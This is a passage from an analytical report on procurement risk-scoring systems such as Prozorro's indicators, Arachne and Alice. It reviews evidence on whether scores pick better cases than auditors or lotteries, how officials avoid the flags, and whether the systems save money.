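It is harder to tell whether auditors now use the indicators more, because there seem to be no published figures for the share of checks that began with an indicator in 2023 or later. These should be easy to produce, since the notice of each check in Prozorro states its grounds. Ostroverkhov wrote in December 2025 that indicators still flagged formal discrepancies with no corruption risk, but he doesn't count the false flags, so his paper doesn't show how common they are under the new list. He proposed that the system automatically correct an indicator, or reduce its weight, when auditors repeatedly found its flags to be false. This would shorten the chain of letters,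 but it would work only if auditors opened enough flagged cases to provide the feedback.

Repairs to Prozorro also remain slow. The company failed to complete six of its ten tasks for improving the electronic system, according to the Accounting Chamber's 2025 review. These tasks may have been unrelated to the indicators, but the indicators depend on the same company. Parliament adopted a new procurement law in May 2026. If it changes the procedures or thresholds, the indicators will need another update, ideally before the first tenders under the new rules.

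### Arachne's reluctant users

National authorities can even ignore Arachne altogether, because the European Commission offers it to them but does not require it. In an early sample of 45 EU funding programmes, only about a third of the managing authorities (the national bodies that run the programmes) used it. The rest gave data quality, false positives and data protection law as reasons.

These are reasonable objections. Arachne's data could be months out of date. The authority's staff spend time checking false positives, while much of any money saved belongs to the EU budget. Arachne also connects named people with companies and politicians, so an authority must be sure that national law allows it to share and use such information.

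But each refusal makes the tool less useful to everyone else. The concentration indicators, for example, can count only the projects that authorities have uploaded. If a contractor has ten projects in a country that does not upload its data and one in a country that does, Arachne will count only one. An authority that tries Arachne may therefore get poor results because other authorities declined to use it.

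In 2026 the European Court of Auditors put the use of Arachne at 65%, but found full use only in Italy. The Court and the earlier study may not have counted the same kinds of bodies, so we can't tell from the two figures how much uptake has grown. "Use" can also mean only that an authority uploads its projects every quarter, without any score affecting its decisions.

This will matter more with Arachne+. Once member states have to supply data, many of the gaps left by countries that stayed out should close, but authorities can still ignore the scores. The share of countries providing data could therefore approach 100% while hardly anyone reads the results. Recording the reason for each check, as Ukraine does, would be a better measure, provided that auditors could name the tool that prompted the check.

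The shorter list of indicators in Arachne+ could mean fewer false positives, but this depends on which ones the Commission dropped. Responsibility is also partly divided, as in Ukraine, because the Commission maintains the software and national authorities must handle the alerts. An authority that finds a misleading indicator still needs the Commission to change it.

### What happens to Alice's alerts

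Brazil's CGU has a simpler arrangement because it both runs Alice and uses the alerts. Auditors tired of a faulty check can complain to colleagues and don't need to persuade another ministry to issue an order.

Alice's alerts arrive by e-mail, so auditors don't have to remember to open a separate system, and the critical ones automatically become audit tasks. An auditor then reads the tender documents and either closes the alert or takes the problem up with the buyer. In Ukraine, an official must first select a purchase from the queue. Alice's critical alerts are probably harder to overlook, because an unfinished task stays on someone's record, while a purchase that nobody selects leaves no sign that anyone considered it.

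Even so, only 14% of the alerts from 2021 had a recorded analysis, though officials may have dealt with some of the others informally. Some auditors may also have skipped alerts because they expected them to be wrong. In the small study of state technology firms, about three quarters of the alerts were wrong.

Alice's low figures cannot be compared with Ukraine's 1.42%, because they measure the share of alerts that auditors examined, while the 1.42% is the share of checks that began with an alert. The share of alerts that led to checks was once fairly similar in the two systems. In 2020 the CGU opened preventive audits on 6% of Alice's alerts. In 2021 Ukrainian auditors recorded 1,030 indicator-based checks, about 5% of the 19,223 purchases that the unofficial tool had listed for the first ten months of the year.

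A low percentage is unavoidable when a system produces far more alerts than auditors can handle. If the CGU doubled the number of alerts and its auditors did the same work as before, the 6% would fall to 3%, even though they relied on Alice just as much. The share of audits that begin with an alert would better show whether auditors rely on the software to choose their cases, but nobody seems to have published that figure for the CGU.

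## Does a score choose cases better than an auditor or a lottery?

Auditors lose something by ignoring a score only if it would have led them to better cases than their own judgement did. An audit office could test this by letting the score pick half of its cases and the auditors pick the other half. Nobody seems to have published such a test for procurement between 2024 and 2026. The nearest recent work, by Babarytskyi and colleagues, compared several ways of flagging Ukrainian food prices with one another, but not with the purchases auditors would have picked.

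The most useful comparisons come from outside tender scoring. One is a simulation based on audits of Brazilian municipalities. It covers procurement fraud, among other things, but scores whole municipalities instead of individual tenders. The other two are field experiments on tax audits in Senegal and pollution inspections in India.

### Score against lottery: Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by lottery. It held about four draws a year, each selecting 50 to 60 municipalities, and exempted cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. The CGU then sent 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for a couple of weeks. They checked a random selection of the federal money it had received in the previous three or four years.

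*A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2021) used the audit results to train a model to predict corruption from 797 items in municipal budgets. A municipality counted as corrupt if the auditors had found severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, favouritism or over-invoicing, and 42% met this standard at their first audit. The model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. It was right 72% of the time on data kept out of the training. Always guessing "not corrupt" would have been right 58% of the time, and a logistic regression was right only 56% of the time.

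The researchers then asked what would have happened if the CGU had audited the municipalities with the highest predicted risk. The lottery led to about 203 audits a year. The last column applies each success rate to that number:

| Selection | Share found corrupt | Corrupt municipalities found per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 46.6% | 95 |
| Highest predicted risk | 85.6% | 174 |
| Highest risk, with equal audit rates for all parties | 83.6% | 170 |

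With targeting, the CGU could also have found the same 95 corrupt municipalities with 45% fewer audits. The published version, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), likewise reports that targeting would find "almost twice as many" corrupt municipalities.

This was a simulation on old audits, from a time when mayors had no reason to disguise their budgets from the model. The labels are also debatable. Another team coded mostly the same audit reports by slightly different rules and counted only 24% as corrupt. The main test split the data by municipality and year, so the model could have been trained on a town's budget from one year and tested on its budget from another. This is a smaller worry, because Ash and colleagues report similar accuracy when they split the data by municipality alone.

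The high base rate matters more for procurement. Because nearly half of all municipalities were corrupt, even a perfect score could only slightly more than double the lottery's success rate, and the model came close to that maximum. Its likelihood ratio for the top group was about 6.8. If only 2% of municipalities had been corrupt, the same ratio would have given a precision of 12%. That is six times the lottery's success rate, but seven out of eight audits would still have found no corruption.

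A lottery is also a weak baseline, since it uses no information about the cases. Few audit offices choose cases at random, and a score that beats chance may still do worse than an experienced auditor.

### Score against inspectors: Senegal

Until 2017 Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. From 2018 the tax administration used a risk score to choose about half of the cases in the participating offices. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues built the score and describe it in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (2022). Four of its indicators flagged discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its imports and government contracts implied. Six flagged anomalies, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms had. The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave discrepancies more weight, because a low margin may only mean a bad year. They avoided machine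 learning, partly so that inspectors could understand the score and partly because there were few digitised audit results to train a model on.

The score chose cases less well than inspectors did, according to Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits the algorithm selected than audits they chose themselves. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

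The size of the gap is uncertain. The preliminary analysis from 2022 found no significant difference in the payments that inspectors demanded from the two groups of firms. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a later version by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, put the shortfall at 89%, and the 2026 figure is about half that. The estimate varies so much between versions that it is a weak basis for any exact claim, but no version shows the score clearly outperforming the inspectors.

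Poor selection by the score is also hard to separate from low effort by the inspectors. The label "New methods" in their spreadsheets showed them which cases they had not picked, so they could give more time to their own. The experiment didn't change their pay or career prospects. In a talk about the study, Brockmeyer reported that the firms' observed characteristics did not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The algorithm's audits that they did carry out were faster and needed fewer staff, which could mean that the cases were simple or that the inspectors had lost interest.

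A small share of the desk audits, which inspectors do from the office, came from a random draw. These cases had the same "New methods" label as the ones the score had picked, so inspectors couldn't tell them apart. Comparing the two groups would therefore show what the score adds to chance, without inspectors' preference for their own cases affecting the result. But only about a tenth of the programme was random, so there is little data for this comparison.

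The researchers also gave inspectors extra information on a random sample of the desk audits, regardless of how the audits had been selected. Some inspectors got the combined data on the firm and others got its three main risk flags. In the preliminary results, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not increase what they found. So the inspectors' success probably didn't depend much on the kind of information the score used.

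### Inspectors against random visits: India

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the inspectors' judgement by adding visits that the inspectors did not choose. They worked with the pollution control board of the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants. The board doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and had to assign the extra visits at random.

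In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that the board was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, but the plants improved their compliance only slightly. Anyone who judged the programme by its citations, as one might judge Ukraine's auditors by their violation counts, would have thought it a great success.

The likely reason was poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated, from 10,000 interactions between plants and the board, that regulation imposed serious costs almost only on extreme polluters. Random visits were less likely to reach such plants, so the average inspection in the group with extra visits imposed about half the cost of an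 ordinary one.

In the final version, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This figure comes from simulations with an economic model. The experiment alone could not provide it, because its visits were added to the usual ones. If the board was already visiting the worst plants ten times a year, more visits might have achieved little however it assigned them.

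The board managed this with poor information about how much each plant polluted. Its judgement was much better than chance, but better measurements would have reduced emissions further. The study did not test a risk score, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better than the board.

### What inspectors know

Bachas and colleagues report that the two methods chose very few of the same firms in Senegal, and that the firms they chose differed mainly in size.

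The firms that inspectors picked declared 53% more turnover on average than those the score picked. Inspectors tended to avoid small firms, while the score treated low declared turnover as a warning sign. Choosing larger firms makes some sense if the aim is to recover money, since the same rate of evasion is worth more at a bigger firm. This preference requires no special insight, and a programmer could add it to a score. The algorithm in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025), which uses Pakistani tax data, goes further by accounting for the revenue an audit recovers, the audit's effect on later tax payments and its cost.

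Other knowledge is harder to put into a database. Senegalese inspectors usually specialise in an industry or a district, so they may know which declared profits are implausible for a particular trade. The committee that approved the full audits could also add firms because someone had denounced them. Records from customs, the treasury or trading partners were available for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, the score predicted evasion better than the inspectors' choices did among firms with such records, and worse among firms without them.

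A second experiment in Senegal, also outside procurement, was more favourable to algorithms. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied how officials in Dakar valued property for tax. A World Bank article on the design describes 268 officials, 96 neighbourhoods and about 40,000 plots. In half the neighbourhoods, officials set the values themselves. In the other half, they entered 18 features of each property, such as its type of fence and whether it had a balcony, and an algorithm calculated the value. The experiment also tested a rule that used only location and built area, with no input from officials.

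The officials' valuations fell short, and Knebelmann and colleagues consider algorithms a promising tool for expanding the tax base. Algorithms may suit this task because much of a house's value depends on its location and size, which an owner can hardly hide. A firm that evades tax, by contrast, can keep the relevant sales out of the records. Procurement is probably somewhere in between, because software can find an inflated price in the records but not the bribe behind it.

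### What discretion costs

An inspector who chooses the cases can take bribes. A firm might pay to stay off the list, or an inspector might open a case in order to be paid for closing it. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), a slide presentation on the Senegalese project, lists corruption, misjudgement and bias as possible drawbacks of discretion.

Success rates can hide this. Suppose ten firms in a district evade tax and the three worst pay the inspector to leave them alone. The inspector audits the other seven, finds evasion in all of them and has a perfect record. A score that picked all ten firms along with five honest ones would be right only two thirds of the time, but it would be more useful because it would catch the three worst evaders. A lottery would also pick the protected firms sometimes, and it is harder to rig with a bribe. That is one reason to keep some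 random audits even where inspectors choose well. Brazil's government adopted its lottery to make the choice fair.

Still, taking the choice away from inspectors does not necessarily stop bribery. In Senegal, the audits the algorithm selected did not reduce corruption. The same inspectors carried them out, so they could presumably still bargain over what they found. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute officials' errors in Dakar to limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. Neither result suggests that an algorithm would reduce bribery in an office where it is routine.

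A score can also be politically awkward. In the Brazilian simulation, targeting audits by score would have led to substantially different audit rates for mayors of different parties, which could look like persecution even if the model had never used party membership. Auditing each party's mayors at the same rate would have lost only about four of the 174 detections.

A score may help even where inspectors still choose most of the cases. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues) estimates that Italy's tax authority could detect as much as 38% more evasion by replacing the least promising 10% of its audits of sole proprietors with cases chosen by an algorithm. The estimate is based on past tax return data, not a trial.

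### Why some audits should be random

Random audits waste effort, but they are the only source of training labels that doesn't depend on someone's earlier choices. Suppose inspectors mostly audit large firms and look at a small firm only after a tip-off:

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms that evade tax | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Firms that inspectors audit | 200 | 20 |
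| Evaders among those audited | 100 (50%) | 16 (80%) |

If the tip-offs aren't in the data, a model trained on these audits will rate small firms as the greater risk, although large firms evade three times as often. Inspectors who followed the model would visit small firms without a tip-off and find evasion in about one in ten. More audits of the same kind would reduce the model's statistical uncertainty without correcting the ranking. If the office instead audited 100 firms of each size, drawn at random, it would expect to find evasion at about 30 large firms and 10 small ones, and a model trained on those audits would correctly rate large firms as the greater risk.

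The main strength of the Brazilian study is that a lottery decided which municipalities the CGU examined, so neither the auditors' suspicions nor the mayors' connections could affect who was in the training data. By contrast, *Predicting politicians misconduct* (2022) trained its models on disciplinary prosecutions of Colombian mayors, so they may partly predict whom the authorities choose to prosecute. Battaglini and colleagues try to correct for human selection without random audits, but any such correction relies on assumptions about how the inspectors chose whom to inspect.

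Labels from randomly selected audits can still be wrong. Brazilian auditors checked only some of the federal money, so officials in a municipality with a clean report could have stolen from a programme the auditors didn't examine. And if inspectors skip the difficult cases, as they might have done with the "New methods" cases in Senegal, the completed audits are no longer a random sample.

Drawing a few audits by lottery can reduce detections only slightly. If the CGU had targeted 183 of its 203 yearly audits and drawn the other 20 by lottery, it would have found about 166 corrupt municipalities, compared with 174 under full targeting. Some tax authorities have used a similar mix. Bachas and colleagues cite a 2011 World Bank study in which the UK chose 55% of its cases by discretion, 35% by risk score and 10% at random. Brazil has also moved toward a mix, and since 2016 has chosen some municipalities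 by a risk score based on earlier audits. Anyone who trains a model on the newer results would need to know which municipalities were chosen by lottery.

Random audits find far fewer cases when wrongdoing is rare. Brazil's first 29 lotteries covered 1,481 municipalities and produced several hundred examples of corruption because corruption was common. If 2% of tenders are corrupt, an office would have to audit about 5,000 at random to find 100 corrupt ones. It could find them with fewer audits by using a weighted sample that favours risky-looking tenders, like the one used for the Ukrainian food prices.

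## Do officials and bidders learn to avoid the flags?

Unlike the mayors in the Brazilian simulation, officials who know which signs the software flags have a reason to hide them. They can keep a purchase just under a threshold, find a second firm to submit a losing bid, move the deal to a procedure or stage that auditors watch less, or keep the revealing data out of the system. This is gaming if the wrongdoing continues without triggering the indicator.

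Good evidence shows that officials respond to rules and audits in some of these ways, but there is very little on how they respond to a risk score. The two best studies concern a legal limit in the Czech Republic and ordinary audits in Chile. They show what officials can do when they have a reason to, but they don't measure how often officials do it to avoid an algorithm's flags.

### Just under the limit

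In July 2006 a Czech reform let public bodies invite five or more firms of their choice to bid on contracts with an expected value below a limit, instead of opening the tender to everyone. For construction the limit was CZK 20 million, about USD 1 million. Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) found that contracts then clustered just below the new limits.

The expected value is easy to adjust. The buyer's own engineers estimate it before the tender, the standard costs they work from aren't binding, and firms may bid more than the estimate. To measure the pile-up, Palguta (2016), in a longer version of the study, sorts contracts into bins CZK 250,000 wide and fits a smooth curve to the number in each bin, ignoring the three bins just below the limit. The curve then predicts how many contracts those three bins would normally hold:

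b = excess contracts in the three bins ÷ average number the curve predicts per bin

| | Construction | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess contracts | 581 | 501 | 282 |
| b | 9.35 | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| Contracts in the three bins, compared with the prediction | 4.1 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Rise in the last bin below the limit after the reform | 156% | 182% | 113% |

A b of 9.35 means the three bins together held an extra 9.35 bins' worth of construction contracts. They held 12.35 bins' worth instead of three, which is about four times the expected number, not ten times.

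The last row of the table is more reliable because it compares the same bin before and after the reform. Officials like round numbers, so contracts clustered near whole millions even when there was no limit, and using the curve wrongly counts some of that clustering as manipulation. The pile-up stayed at the same number of crowns until 2010 even though construction prices changed, so it probably didn't reflect what buyers needed.

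The excess contracts made up 11% of those that buyers awarded through the new procedure. This figure estimates how many contracts officials placed under the limit, not how many were corrupt. An official might lower a contract's estimated value to get a road repaired sooner, or to invite firms that did good work last time. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation below similar limits in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials.

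Officials might treat an alert threshold the same way. An official who knew the minimum value that an audit body had set in Alice 360 could lower an estimate to stay below it. A cut-off in a composite score would be harder to avoid, because the official would also have to know the formula and the data behind it.

### A second bidder for show

A favoured firm that expects to be the only bidder can ask a friendly company to submit a higher offer. This takes little effort and can change the risk score a lot. In the invented tender for school meals, a sham bid would lower the Corruption Risk Index from 0.36 to 0.21 and the trained model's estimated probability of corruption from 50% to 27%, even though the same firm would win at the same price.

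A 2012 Czech law gave buyers an even stronger reason to find a second bidder, because it barred them from awarding a contract if only one firm had bid. Titl estimates in *The One and Only* that the ban reduced prices by 6.1% relative to the estimated cost, and finds no evidence of lower quality. A sham rival gives the favoured firm no reason to charge less, so at least some of the new competition was probably real. An earlier version of the paper also reports that buyers wrote longer descriptions of what they wanted and gave firms more time to prepare bids.

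But the same version found no price reduction for politically connected or anonymously owned firms. Those firms may have brought sham rivals, or real competitors may have lost because officials still favoured the usual winner. We can't tell which from the average reduction of 6.1%, which could come from a cut of about 9% in two thirds of the contracts and none in the rest. The average also depends on honest estimates, because a buyer can make any price look lower by raising the estimate.

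In March 2015, the Czech Republic stopped requiring officials to cancel tenders with only one bid, according to Mondaq's *Amendment To The Public Procurement Act*, which counts the requirement among the more problematic obstacles in Czech procurement.

Investigators do find coordinated bids. Brazil's competition authority has a tool called Cérebro that looks for cover bids (offers meant to lose), firms taking turns to win, and similarities in the text and metadata of rival offers. Dantas and Martins describe a 2018 operation, based on the tool's results, that identified 13 suspicious firms, evidence of collusion in 50 tenders, and signs of coordination in more than 4,700.

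In Ukraine, the Antimonopoly Committee checks whether rival bids came from the same internet address. According to UNN's *Twin procedures and supplementary agreements*, a news report on common schemes, bidders get round this check, so investigators have to look for related owners and similar documents. Neither case shows that firms adopted cover bids because of a single-bidder flag, since cartels also need losing bids to make a fixed price look competitive, with or without automated monitoring.

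### Away from the auction

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from Chile. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studied what public bodies there bought after an audit. Auditors pick the bodies they worry about, so simply comparing audited and unaudited bodies would be misleading. The researchers instead used the way Chile's Comptroller, the national audit office, chose its cases in 2011 and 2012.

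The Comptroller sorted public bodies by risk and gave those of medium risk, nearly 59% of the total, an "importance score" based mainly on size, including budget, assets and staff. Each of its internal units divided the range of scores into three equal parts, for low, medium and high importance. A hospital just above a cut-off was therefore much like one just below it, but was 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to have an audit. If the two groups then bought things differently, the audits were the likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

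Bodies just above the cut-off spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their money through auctions than bodies just below it, and 6 to 8 points more through direct purchases. Only some of these bodies had an extra audit, so the effect on each one that did must have been larger. The direction of that effect is much more certain than its size. Dividing by the difference in audit rates gives a shift of roughly 35 to 50 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this figure is unreliable.

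The Comptroller's leaders were surprised, since the government had been promoting auctions and they expected audits to help. To find the cause, they agreed to run additional audits in 2015 and record every check. These covered 105 contracts at 18 public bodies:

| | Auction | Direct purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found per contract | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | about 9 | about 9 |
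| Contracts marked for formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

Officials who ran auctions made no more mistakes per check than those who bought directly, but they had to pass many more checks because an auction has more steps and leaves more documents. The difference in the number of checks hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the type and size of the purchase.

The harm can therefore occur without corrupt intent. If an honest official makes mistakes that fail nine of every 100 audit checks, an auction will produce between four and five infractions, and a direct purchase fewer than two. The official can reduce the number by being more careful, but it is easier to stop running auctions. In a survey of 213 Chilean procurement officers, 66% thought an infraction was very likely to bring a reprimand from a supervisor, and 73% considered the overall consequences at least as bad as losing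 5% of their income the following year.

Officials still had to justify buying directly, and over half of the shift came from purchases they labelled emergencies. The share of spending on these purchases rose by 4 to 5 percentage points from a base of about 1%. Audits seem unlikely to have caused so many real emergencies. Competition also fell, because the money moved mainly from auctions with more than three bidders to purchases that required only one quote. Firms that had not sold to the same body before won fewer contracts. Prices rose by 10% to 15%, but the researchers could measure this only for a small group of standard products for which the shift in procedure was large.

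Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Officials might have expected to be safe from another audit the next year, but bodies above the cut-off were no less likely to be audited then. Officials might also have been too busy with the audit to organise auctions, but the median officer spent only five hours on it.

The effect was about half as large in the second year. Officials may have returned to auctions, or the comparison group may have caught up. Many bodies in that group were audited themselves a year later, and 80% of surveyed officers said they learned about the audit process from other public bodies.

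Software that counts flags could create the same incentive. A competitive tender in Prozorro leaves a record of deadlines, bidders, rejections and complaints, each of which can set off an indicator, while a direct contract leaves a much shorter record. Nobody has shown that the indicators drove Ukrainian buyers to direct contracts, which were already common for other reasons. But an audit office that ranks purchases by number of flags should at least compare each purchase with others that used the same procedure. For Chile, Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the steps in an auction, or looking more closely at the reasons officials give for avoiding one.

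Buyers can also use failed tenders to avoid competitive bidding. UNN describes Ukrainian buyers who announce several identical tenders at once and cancel them, because two cancellations allow them to negotiate with a supplier of their choice. UNN doesn't say how common this is.

### After the signature

Most indicators cover how a firm won the contract, so the parties may find it safer to make the deal worse afterwards, through amendments. Ukraine's two newest indicators are meant to catch this. They flag contracts with three or more amendments or at least two "quality" ones.

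StateWatch reports that the contracts flagged in the first two weeks were worth about EUR 790 million, and that some had as many as 11 amendments. A subsidiary of Ukrainian Railways planned to buy diesel for UAH 1.46 billion, but the total rose to UAH 1.53 billion after five amendments, two of them citing quality. The state forestry company signed fuel contracts for UAH 1 billion and amended them 11 times, but the total fell to UAH 946 million. An indicator that counts amendments doesn't show whether a contract's total rose or fell.

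No one has counted how many of the flags were right, and there is no evidence that officials turned to amendments because auditors were watching the tenders. Honest parties have many reasons to amend a long contract, because fuel prices and exchange rates change while it runs.

The new indicators would also be easy to evade. The parties could put all their changes into two amendments, or cite exchange rates instead of quality. The early results can't show whether this happens, because many of the flagged contracts must have been amended before anyone knew about the indicators.

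### Blank fields and hidden owners

The simplest way to avoid an indicator is to leave out the data it needs. This is hard to study, because a missing record looks the same whether someone hid it or forgot it. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio studied two sets of Italian roadwork contracts. In the smaller set, they could not find the call for tenders for 33% of contracts, and 42% had none of the information that buyers must send to the anti-corruption authority.

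The missing data here are not evidence of concealment. About 40% of the contracts were at or below EUR 40,000, where the authority's regular data collection does not apply, and this probably explains most of the 42%. Contracts with a missing call were also no more likely to go to firms under police investigation. Missing data are a problem for the software whatever the cause.

Hidden ownership is a better-documented problem. Czech law allowed companies to issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and can change hands without a record. Software that matches bidders' owners with officials would have found nothing for these companies, because no list of their owners existed. According to Palguta, 277 such firms won contracts between 2005 and 2010, about a fifth of all winning joint-stock companies.

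After the 2006 reform, the share of construction contracts just below the limit that went to anonymously owned firms roughly tripled, a rise of about three percentage points. The rise was smaller and less certain for services, and there was none for goods. Construction and services were also the two sectors where officials manipulated values most. Construction contracts just below the limit cost about 9 percentage points more, relative to the estimate, when an anonymously owned firm won. Both results are consistent with officials steering work to firms in which they had a secret interest, but neither proves it. The jobs may have been worth more than the estimates, and the study has no data on their quality.

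Officials can also enter false data. An inflated estimate makes an inflated price look normal, or even like a saving. DOZORRO, a Ukrainian monitoring project, found in 2024 that about one hryvnia in 13 in the contracts it monitored was an overpayment. Its analysts blame builders who raise the price of materials because the buyer's estimate is high enough to allow it. A vague product code can prevent software from comparing prices. Ukrainian auditors have found many wrong codes, but most could be ordinary mistakes, and there seems to be no estimate of how many were deliberate.

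### Are the best-known flags the least useful?

If corrupt officials avoid the flags they know about, those flags should gradually stop predicting corruption. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio argue that this has happened in Italy. They conclude that the most obvious flags, which the anti-corruption authority can track, have either no link with corruption or a negative one. Their main examples are urgency clauses and the length of the bidding period.

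Their regressions don't support this very well. In the table, a positive number means that the feature was more common among contracts won by firms under police investigation:

| Feature of the tender | Does the authority track it? | Main data | Smaller dataset, all indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency clause | Yes | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| More days to bid | Yes | −0.003 | 0.008 |
| Fewer days than the law requires | Yes | 0.000 | **0.021** |
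| Scoring rule that includes quality | Yes | **0.008** | −0.005 |
| More points for quality | No | not available | **0.024** |

Only the numbers in bold are statistically significant, two of them just at the lenient 10% level. The urgency result could reflect chance, or a rule change that Decarolis and Giorgiantonio mention in a footnote. During these years the government raised the limit for negotiating without claiming urgency from EUR 200,000 to EUR 1 million, so both honest and corrupt officials had less need to claim it.

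The bidding period is an even weaker example. The negative number means that risky firms won less often when bidders had more time, as the usual red flag predicts. In the smaller dataset the sign is reversed, and neither result is significant. An illegally short bidding period, which the authority can calculate, is also one of the clearest signals in the table. If officials were avoiding the flags they knew about, this one should have been among the first to stop working.

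The untracked indicators did provide some information. Two clauses about subcontracting had much larger coefficients than anything in the table, but these coefficients were nearly equal in size and had opposite signs, so they would nearly cancel out in a contract with both clauses. As reported earlier, adding all the new indicators to the regression hardly improved its detection rate.

The proposed cause is also questionable, because experts in the field told Decarolis and Giorgiantonio that investigators did not specifically monitor any of the indicators. Officials could still have believed that investigators did, but the data don't measure what officials believed or record when a flag became known. A proper test would compare the same indicator before and after its publication.

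The two researchers' better argument considers what an official loses by avoiding a flag. Suppose a corrupt official can earn EUR 50,000 by steering a tender with a scoring rule and EUR 30,000 with a price-only auction, and getting caught would cost EUR 400,000. The official comes out ahead by giving up the scoring rule only if using it raises the risk of getting caught by more than five percentage points, since 5% of EUR 400,000 is the EUR 20,000 difference. A well-known flag can therefore remain useful if the official needs the behaviour it detects. An urgency label is probably easier to give up than control over the scoring.

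### Should the rules be secret?

Brazil's CGU withholds the details of Alice's rules so that people can't use them to evade the checks. Ukraine's finance ministry publishes its indicators, and anyone can apply them to Prozorro's open records. StateWatch expects journalists and civil society groups, as well as regulators, to use the new amendment flags.

The Czech contracts are the best argument for secrecy, because they show how precisely officials can target a number they know. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio also recommend limiting access to information about which features the authorities monitor and how they use the data. Chile is weaker evidence for secrecy. The Comptroller kept its importance score secret and changed the weights every year, and public bodies did not bunch on the safe side of the cut-offs. But they would have struggled to do so even if they had known the formula, because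 a hospital can't easily shrink its staff and budget to avoid an audit, and the cut-offs also depended on other bodies' scores.

Chile also shows the limits of secrecy. Officials didn't know how the Comptroller chose whom to audit, but they learned from the audits what it checked, and they used auctions less as a result. Officials could similarly learn Alice's rules from the results sent to the purchasing body, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

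Publishing the indicators lets a buyer check a tender before an auditor does. It also lets outsiders find bad indicators, as StateWatch did when it read the "quality" amendments and found that most were administrative. Publication can also deter people who would not otherwise know that anyone was checking. However, there is no good evidence that Ukrainian buyers correct mistakes because the indicators are public. Buyers in Minas Gerais corrected nearly all the faults that auditors confirmed, but they did so after receiving letters about particular tenders, which can be sent without publishing the rules.

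Publishing an indicator does the least harm when the easiest way to avoid being flagged is to behave better. A buyer who extends a deadline by three weeks to avoid a short-deadline flag still gives honest competitors more time, but arranging a sham second bid improves nothing. The Czech ban on single-bid awards may have brought in both genuine and sham bidders, so its average effect on prices is encouraging but doesn't show that every new bidder was real.

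An audit office could also publish the signs it looks for but keep the weights and cut-offs secret and change them each year. It could keep a few indicators secret too, and compare their trends with those of the published ones. If the published flags became rarer while the hidden ones became more common, officials might be switching to other forms of wrongdoing instead of stopping. This would work only until the hidden indicators became known, so the office would need to keep adding new ones.

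An office could also rotate the checks it acts on. Suppose it publishes 40 checks but each month secretly picks ten whose alerts it will follow up. An official whose tender fails one check has a 25% chance of an inquiry, and one whose tender fails four has a 70% chance. The office would ignore three quarters of the tenders that fail a single check, but most offices don't have time to review them all anyway. The software can still record every alert in case auditors want to review a purchase later. A few random audits would add some risk for officials who had learned to avoid triggering any of the 40 checks.

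None of these arrangements seems to have had a proper trial in procurement. Ukraine's amendment indicators would allow a simple one, because they have a sharp cut-off, a known starting date and public data. Researchers could count the contracts with exactly two amendments before and after late 2025. If these became more common as contracts with three became rarer, buyers would probably be responding to the flag. Researchers would then have to check whether total price increases had also fallen, since buyers could avoid the flag by fitting the same increase into two amendments.

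## Do the systems reduce corruption or waste?

A scoring system can be worth its cost even if officials learn to avoid some of the flags, as long as it stops enough bad purchases. Operators report large benefits, but none of the procurement figures below comes with a control group, so we can't tell from them how much corruption or waste there would have been without the software. Many also don't measure money saved.

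### The value of a suspended tender

The CGU's best-known figure for Alice is R$9.7 billion, which according to Rocha and colleagues is the value of tenders with signs of fraud or error that buyers suspended or cancelled between 2019 and June 2022. The yearly totals vary a lot: R$3.74 billion in 2019, R$0.50 billion in 2020, R$2.70 billion in 2021 and R$2.76 billion in the first half of 2022. For 2020, Dantas and Martins quote a different CGU total, R$718 million.

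The 2019 figure of R$3.74 billion probably comes from very few purchases. The CGU intervened that year in 41 tenders worth about R$4.2 billion in total. If the R$3.74 billion covers the 24 tenders that buyers revoked or suspended, those averaged about R$156 million each.

The value of a suspended tender can be much larger than the amount the public saves. Suppose a ministry expects to pay R$10 million for laptops. After an alert, it suspends the tender, lowers its estimate to R$9 million and starts again, and the winning firm charges R$8.2 million. Without the alert, competition would have brought the price down to R$8.5 million. The public has therefore saved R$300,000, although the CGU can record R$10 million as suspended and the estimate has fallen by R$1 million. If the ministry had to rent laptops during the delay, it saved even less.

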